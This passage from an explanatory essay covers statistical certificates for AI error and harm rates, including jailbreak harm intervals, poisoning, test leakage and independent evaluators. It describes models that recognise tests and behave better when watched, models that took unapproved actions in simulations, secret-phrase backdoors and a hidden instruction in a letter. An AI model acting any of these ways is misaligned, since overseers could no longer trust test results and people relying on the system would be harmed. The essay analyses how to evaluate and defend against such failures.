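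The results for six models from 2024 and 2025 differed widely. The median interval for the rate of harmful conversations was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with some jailbreaks added, and 0.1% to 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 on chemical and biological weapons. The second interval corresponds to one harmful conversation in 50. A model with no harmful conversations in 50 would still have an upper limit of 7.1%, so 50 conversations can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Certifying a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 conversations without a harmful answer. Three of the six authors work at Amazon, whose Nova Premier was one of the two safest models in the results.

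Both certificates depend on prompts that the researchers invented, and nobody knows how closely these resemble what real attackers type. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing a source of prompts exactly, so that another tester can draw from the same source or change one part of it. Others can then criticise the choice of source, but an exact description doesn't make the source realistic. The paper also describes earlier certificates that fit the same scheme, including ones for questions about linked general or medical facts and for an agent's choice of tools. In one of the paper's own certificates, a small model, Qwen-3 4B, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

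### Estimating rare harmful answers

A popular chatbot can give a harmful answer every day even if a test of several thousand prompts finds none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) studies the chance of harm for a single fixed prompt. The same prompt can lead to different answers because a language model draws each word, or part of a word, at random from probabilities it has computed. If a tester samples many answers and none is harmful, the binomial interval for the harm rate starts at zero, so it can't show any danger.

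Their method searches for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to turn up. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. Adding up the probabilities of the distinct harmful answers the search finds gives a lower limit on the harm rate, because any it misses can only raise the total. Once part of an answer is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. Patterns in the model's internal activity guide the search. If they guide it poorly, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the lower limit is still valid.

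This lower limit needs no confidence level. If the limit is one in a million, and users send the prompt ten million times a day, the company should expect at least ten harmful answers a day. A regulator could use such a result to reject a model but never to approve one, since the true rate may be much higher. The result also depends on an oracle, a person or program that decides which answers are harmful.

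Developers can use extrapolation to estimate the danger over many prompts. A developer measures how likely each of, say, 1,000 prompts is to produce a harmful answer, studies how the highest of these probabilities rise as the sample grows, and extends the trend to a million prompts. Nazeri and colleagues observe that existing estimates of harm over sampled prompts, by Jones and colleagues and by Wu and Hilton, come without guarantees of accuracy. The trend may not continue, just as RoMA's bell curve may not hold far beyond the highest recorded score. Such an estimate could still give a developer reason to delay a release, but it can't replace the upper limit in a certificate.

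### Models that recognise tests

A more serious problem than choosing which cases to test is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Unlike a photograph taken for a test, which looks like any other photograph, a test for an agent often looks artificial, with an invented company, a few tidy files and a convenient opportunity to misbehave. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that leading models can often distinguish tests from real use, and that some write in their reasoning that a situation is probably a test. In some experiments, models behaved worse after researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition.

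Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.1%. If it recognised 2,700 of them as tests and behaved better for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 1%. If it recognised all of them, the test gives no limit. The tester doesn't know how many the agent recognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

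Recognising a simulation could also make a model look worse than it is. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite evaluations by several laboratories in which models in long simulated interactions took actions their operators had not approved. A model that treats a simulation as fiction might do things there that it would not do in a real office.

The best way to keep a model from recognising a test is to draw the test cases from real use. A frozen model given the same input produces the same probabilities, whether or not anyone is testing it, so testers can replay a random sample of real requests without revealing the test. This works well for single answers. An agent, however, needs websites and colleagues that respond to its actions, and a simulation of these may reveal that it is being tested. A new model also has no real users before its release, though its developer can use requests sent to the previous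 version.

Developers can instead review a random sample of real tasks after release, as an evaluator inside the company might. The agent then can't tell which tasks they will review, but some harm may happen before the review. Researchers can also ask a model to separate test tasks from real ones, then remove whatever identifies the tests. If the model does no better than chance, the test is more credible, although the model might still respond to a difference it does not report. None of these methods would catch a model that behaves well until it meets a rare cue, such as a particular date, that appears in none of the sampled tasks.

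### Can a large model be both accurate and secure?

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the trouble begins in training. By security they mean protecting the private information in the training data and resisting poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material there. They make three main assumptions about large models:

- **User-generated data.** The most accurate models need text from ordinary users, which nobody has verified. A billion people who each write a page a day produce about 100 times as many words in a decade as all the world's books contain.
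- **Memorisation.** High accuracy requires very large models that memorise much of this text.
- **Diverse users.** People write very different things, even when they complete a phrase as short as "vaccines are".

Training repeatedly averages adjustments computed from different users' data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore argue that training a model securely is unlikely to be easier than computing an average securely. Statisticians have proved limits on how accurate a secure average can be, and the achievable accuracy falls as the number of parameters grows and as honest users' data differ more.

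A simple case shows why diversity matters. Suppose 10% of the texts about a medicine make an unusual claim. These texts might come from patients with a real but uncommon experience, or from a competitor's fake accounts. If the texts are the same in both situations, training produces the same model, which will be wrong in one of them.

The argument is plausible, but its assumptions are open to question. Developers can depend less on anonymous users by filtering their data, paying experts to write more of it, and training on problems whose answers a computer can check. The argument also extends results about averages to language models only by analogy. Finally, the limits rule out combining perfect accuracy with strong security, but they don't establish how accurate a reasonably secure model can be.

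The argument does not rule out generalisation certificates, because they concern a finished model. If poisoned data have made a model answer ordinary questions wrongly, testing it on a random sample of those questions will reveal the problem. But if the poison takes effect only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, the test will almost certainly miss it, so a certificate can't replace checks on where the training data came from.

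### Certifying one narrow use

Many of these difficulties disappear if the certificate covers a single use of a general model. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. The cases come from the letters that reach the hospital. The model has two possible outputs, and two consultants can agree on the right one for most letters. The task takes one step. The test letters are real, so they look no different from the letters the model will sort later. The binomial calculation then works as it did for the retina program.

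The hospital may be able to reuse its letters to test a new version of the model. They are still fresh cases for that version if the developer has learned nothing from them and the hospital has not used them to adjust its instructions to the model. Sending the letters to the developer's online service could let the developer learn from them, so the hospital would need a contract that forbids the developer to keep them. It would also need the developer to keep each version fixed, because an unannounced update would void the certificate.

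Restricting a model to a narrow use makes it easier to certify but not more accurate. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite a 2024 study in which specialised legal tools gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers, even though some companies advertised their products as free of such errors. A certificate with an upper limit on the error rate would have exposed this claim as false. A narrow test can also find failures that a general average hides. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, on driving scenes and found that it responded safely in at most 10% of right turns in rain.

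Adversaries remain a problem. Someone could hide an instruction in a referral letter telling the model to mark it urgent, and a sample of past letters may contain no such trick. The hospital can limit the damage with ordinary software that accepts only "urgent" or "routine" as an answer, so a manipulated letter can at worst be put in the wrong category. If the hospital later lets the same model write to patients or book operations, the outputs are open-ended again and the certificate no longer applies.

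An agent needs similar restrictions on what it can do. A company could certify an invoice-paying agent by checking whether it sent the right amount to the right account for a random sample of invoices. But a fraudster who finds one false invoice that the agent will pay can send it to every company that uses the same agent. Requiring a person to approve large payments would limit those losses, whatever the agent's certified error rate.

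## Who would check a certificate, and how could it be gamed?

Fraudsters have a reason to look for weaknesses in a certified agent, and if hospitals and banks may buy only certified systems, the companies that make those systems have a reason to look for weaknesses in the test. The binomial formula gives a valid limit only when the count of errors comes from an honestly run test, and a buyer who sees only the limit can't tell whether it did. Much of what goes wrong with these tests is also accidental.

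### Leaked cases, easy cases and swapped models

Test cases can leak into training by accident, for example when a hospital supplies photographs for both training and testing and some patients appear in both sets. Suppose the retina program has a true error rate of 3% and has memorised the answers to 200 of its 2,000 test photographs. It should make about 54 errors instead of 60, so a small leak changes the result of this kind of test only slightly. To appear to have a 1% error rate, the program would need to have memorised two-thirds of the cases. Language models are more exposed because a whole benchmark may be on the internet, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. The best protection is to use test cases that did not exist when the developer froze the system.

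A developer who picks the test cases by hand can do more harm. Tan and colleagues trained one image network on correct labels and another on data with 10% of the labels corrupted, then put together 100 test pictures on which both scored 90%. On the full test set, the networks scored 88% and 75%. A network that is right 75% of the time would score 90% or more in only about one in 7,000 random draws of 100 pictures, so the trick fails if somebody else draws the cases at random.

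An easy operational domain has a similar effect, even though the certificate is true. Suppose the retina program is wrong in 1% of cases with the newest camera and 8% with older ones, and its maker certifies it only for the newest camera. A group of clinics that uses the program for all its patients, but photographs 40% of them with older cameras, will see an error rate of 3.8%. Buyers could protect themselves by working out what share of their patients the certificate covers.

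Finally, a company can certify one model and supply another. If the program runs on the clinic's own computer, an inspector can compare a digital fingerprint of the installed files with that of the tested ones. This check is impossible for an online service, where the customer sees only the answers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to one model and then prove cryptographically that a given answer came from it. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much work as producing it.

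Proving every answer this way is too expensive, but spot checks might be enough. If a cheaper model secretly handles 10% of requests, a random sample of 29 requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one that it handled. Proving those 29 answers would cost about as much as producing 2,000 to 2,800 ordinary ones. The check works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which requests the inspector will choose.

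### Reporting the best of many

A developer who tests many versions on the same cases and reports the best one is partly reporting luck. As with the 20 candidate versions of the retina program, a stricter confidence level for each version corrects for this. For $C$ versions, all fixed before the test, Hoeffding's margin becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 2,000 test cases and 95% confidence, the margin and the exact limit grow as follows:

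| Versions tested | Hoeffding's margin | Exact limit if the best version makes 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 1.45% |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 1.7% |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 5.5 points | 2.4% |

The correction is small, but only an honest developer will apply it. Suppose that 100 versions all have a true error rate of 2% and tend to fail on different cases. On a test of 2,000 cases, each makes 40 errors on average, but the luckiest will probably make about 25. A developer who reports only that version gets an upper limit of 1.7%, which is below the true rate. Correcting for all 100 versions raises the limit to 2.3%.

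The correction also fails if the developer uses each score to design the next version. For example, if 1,000 programs answer at random on a yes-or-no task with 2,000 test cases, the best will score about 54%. If the developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote will get about 71% of the test cases right but will still be no better than a coin toss on new ones. The margin for choosing among 1,000 fixed programs is 5 points, but the gap here between the test score and accuracy on new cases is 21 points. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes more generally that an analyst who adapts to earlier results can, in principle, overfit badly after relatively few queries.

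Software that sits between the developer and the test set can limit this. The "reusable holdout" described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) compares each model's score on the training data with its score on the test set. If the two are close, it reports the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added, so the developer learns little about any single test case. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), methods that add noise can, in the worst case, answer quadratically more queries than ordinary reuse allows.

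### How much reuse distorts results in practice

The worst case seems to be rare among researchers. Kaggle, a company that runs data analysis competitions, shows entrants their scores on one test set during the contest, then ranks them on another at the end. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that comparing the two sets of results often reveals significant overfitting to the first test set. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a later study of a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of overfitting.

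ImageNet is a harder test, because researchers have probably queried its 50,000 test pictures thousands of times. Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy generally fell, but the models that did best on the old pictures also did best on the new ones, even though developers had more time to adapt the newer models to the old set. Another team found no overfitting on MNIST. One likely reason is that most models are similar. If a new model makes nearly the same mistakes as the last one, its score gives the developer little new information about the test set.

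These results are more reassuring for a researcher than for a regulator, because a researcher mainly wants to know which model is better, whereas a certificate states how often one model is wrong. Accuracy seems to have fallen on the new pictures mostly because people selected them slightly differently, and that fall could make a certificate false even if nobody had reused the test set. The contestants also had no product to sell, and the studies predate models trained on much of the internet.

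The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and turning each one into a validation set after its round. A regulator could do the same with certification samples. After each test, it could give the cases to the developer for training, which would also reduce the waste of scarce patient data.

### Who should run the test?

The provider can test most cheaply because it already has the system and the engineers. Under the EU AI Act, most makers of high-risk systems do their own assessments. But the provider also has the most to gain from a flattering result. Self-testing could still be credible if the provider had to register each test before running it and keep every test case, so that an inspector could repeat a random selection of the tests.

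A notified body is more independent, but the provider chooses it and pays its fees, so a body with a reputation for strictness may lose customers. The body would also need its own test cases to produce a sound certificate, because checking the provider's arithmetic would not reveal that the provider had hand-picked the photographs.

A government laboratory doesn't need to please the companies it tests, and it can keep one secret sample for a whole industry. NIST has long tested face recognition programs this way, running companies' software on images the companies have not seen. If 100 companies each submit one program and learn only whether it passed, each certificate is still valid by itself. But a clinic that buys the program with the lowest limit has chosen the best of 100, so it should use the wider margin. Few governments have such a laboratory for medical or credit software. Britain's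 AI Security Institute, for instance, concentrates on security risks from advanced AI.

Private companies already sell assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 such companies in the UK market, employing about 12,500 people. The department could not tell how good their work is. Some certifications of competence exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Assurance companies also struggle to find staff who combine technical, legal and sector knowledge, and their clients often refuse to share data or details of a model, partly to protect trade secrets.

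A generalisation certificate would avoid some of these difficulties, because the tester needs fresh cases and specialists to label them, but not the program's parameters. But a tester who has to rule out leakage and can't get recent cases would need access to the training data to search it. Private testing would also let a company pay several laboratories for separate tests and publish only the best result. If its program were exactly at the acceptance threshold, using four laboratories would raise its chance of a pass from 5% to about 19%.

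The department considered registering individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting whole firms. It preferred to start with professionals because it judged the market too young for the other two. It excluded the certification of AI products from the plan, so the plan might train people to check generalisation certificates but would not create the certificates themselves.

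### What embedded evaluators see

In autumn 2026, two leading AI companies gave outsiders much deeper access than ordinary product testers get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks those redactions are justified.

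OpenAI followed in November, on more limited terms. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. It takes no payment, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits on its work.

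These evaluators produce expert judgements, because nobody can randomly sample the ways a model might undermine its developer's controls. An evaluator with access to training records and internal discussions can notice a problem that no test set contains, so their work is a better guide to catastrophic risk than a certificate would be. The new audits in Illinois will probably depend on similar judgement.

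The disadvantage is that outsiders find a judgement harder to check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic redacted part of the evidence. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking to see the full report in confidence by 11 December. A second laboratory could check a test-set bound by drawing its own sample and repeating the test, without seeing any trade secrets.

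A further problem is that developers may pay the testers who evaluate them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. For certificates, developers could pay into a common fund and the authority could assign the tester.

### Checking without seeing the data

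A checker may want evidence from training data that it has no right to see, such as patients' records. Tan and colleagues designed their stability score, called directional sharpness, so that a provider can prove a model's score without revealing the data.

The idea starts from the observation that networks tend to generalise better if small changes to their parameters hardly affect the training loss. Older measures of this sharpness test the trained network once, usually on all the training data together. That can hide trouble, because the changes that individual cases call for may point in different directions and cancel out. Directional sharpness uses a random batch of only 8 or 16 training cases. It measures how steeply the loss on that batch would rise, makes a small adjustment to the network, and repeats this with new batches for five or ten steps. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps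 the logarithm defined, the score is

$$\mathrm{Std}\left(\ln\frac{s_t^2}{L_t}\right),$$

the standard deviation over the steps, where $s_t$ is the sharpness at step $t$ and $L_t$ is the loss on that batch. A low score means that the network stayed stable.

In an experiment with 1,152 image networks, this score tracked the gap between training and test loss better than older measures did. Its rank correlation with the gap (Kendall's tau) was about 0.70, compared with 0.58 for the best older measure. Ignoring ties, the score put about 85% of pairs of networks in the right order. It also exposed faults that test accuracy missed. A network with a backdoor, which makes it misbehave when a picture contains a hidden trigger, had the same test accuracy as a clean one but a score about 16 times as high. The score could therefore be a useful check alongside a test-set bound.

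The secrecy comes from a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The provider commits to a training set, and a public random number determines the batches. The proof then shows that the score for this model and this training set is below a stated value. Tan and colleagues estimate that this proof would take about 89 minutes for VGG-11, an image network, while proving that the provider had carried out the whole training run correctly would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years. They extrapolated both figures from the published speed of another system.

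The proof assumes that the training data are authentic. A provider that could invent the data might choose a set on which a bad model looks stable, so somebody else, such as the hospitals that supplied the records, would have to confirm that the data are real. Even with authentic data, the score only correlates with generalisation and does not guarantee a maximum error rate. The correlation may also fail for a new kind of network. To choose a passing score, a regulator would need other models for the same task whose quality it already knew, presumably from testing them.

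Cryptography might be more useful for the ordinary test. A provider could prove that the model it had committed to gave certain answers on 2,000 fresh cases, and anyone with the correct answers could then count the errors and compute a binomial limit on the error rate. At FlashProve's overhead, proving those answers would cost as much as generating 140,000 to 190,000 ordinary ones. It would probably be cheaper to let the tester run the model inside a secure computer, as Britain's AI Security Institute has tried with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

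### Costs and small firms

Most of the cost of a certificate doesn't depend on how many customers the developer has. Suppose three specialists are each paid £5 a photograph to label the same 2,000 photographs. The labels cost £30,000, which is £10 per clinic for a company with 3,000 clinics and £10,000 per clinic for one with three. A new version of the system may need a new sample.

Delay can matter as much as money. The British roadmap cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that certification took six months to a year on average, and that many companies stayed out because of the cost. A developer that updates its program every month could not work with a scheme that slow. Counting errors on a prepared sample should take far less time than a full security evaluation, but the survey still suggests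 that a badly run scheme would protect large companies from small competitors.

Sharing the cost of collecting and labelling test samples would be better than lowering the standard of proof for small companies, because a missed disease harms a patient just as much when the company is small. A public laboratory could collect and label one sample for each common use, charge according to the developer's size, and replace the sample regularly.

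### Should a certificate protect its holder from lawsuits?

Companies would be more eager to get certificates if the certificates protected them in court. Another argument for this protection is consistency. If an authority has decided that a program may be wrong in 2% of cases, a court that treats each of those errors as proof of a defect partly reverses that decision.

American law on medical devices ties protection from lawsuits to how closely the regulator examined the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval bars many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused similar protection to a device cleared through the less demanding 510(k) procedure. On that principle, a generalisation certificate should protect its holder very little, because it covers only the average error rate on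 one source of cases. A company could reasonably use it to rebut the charge that it never measured how often its program fails. The certificate shouldn't help a company that knew the program missed one type of tumour, sold it for use outside the certified domain, or hid 99 failed versions.

Full immunity would also remove a reason to improve. A developer whose system met the threshold could ignore a cheap correction, and the injured patient would bear the loss. Insurance is a better way to manage the risk. If a certified limit of 1.45% holds, a clinic that treats 10,000 patients a year should expect at most 145 wrong decisions, and an insurer can set a premium from that figure and the usual cost of a mistake. The tester should also be liable if it issues a false certificate through careless sampling, since otherwise it has little reason to turn away a paying customer.
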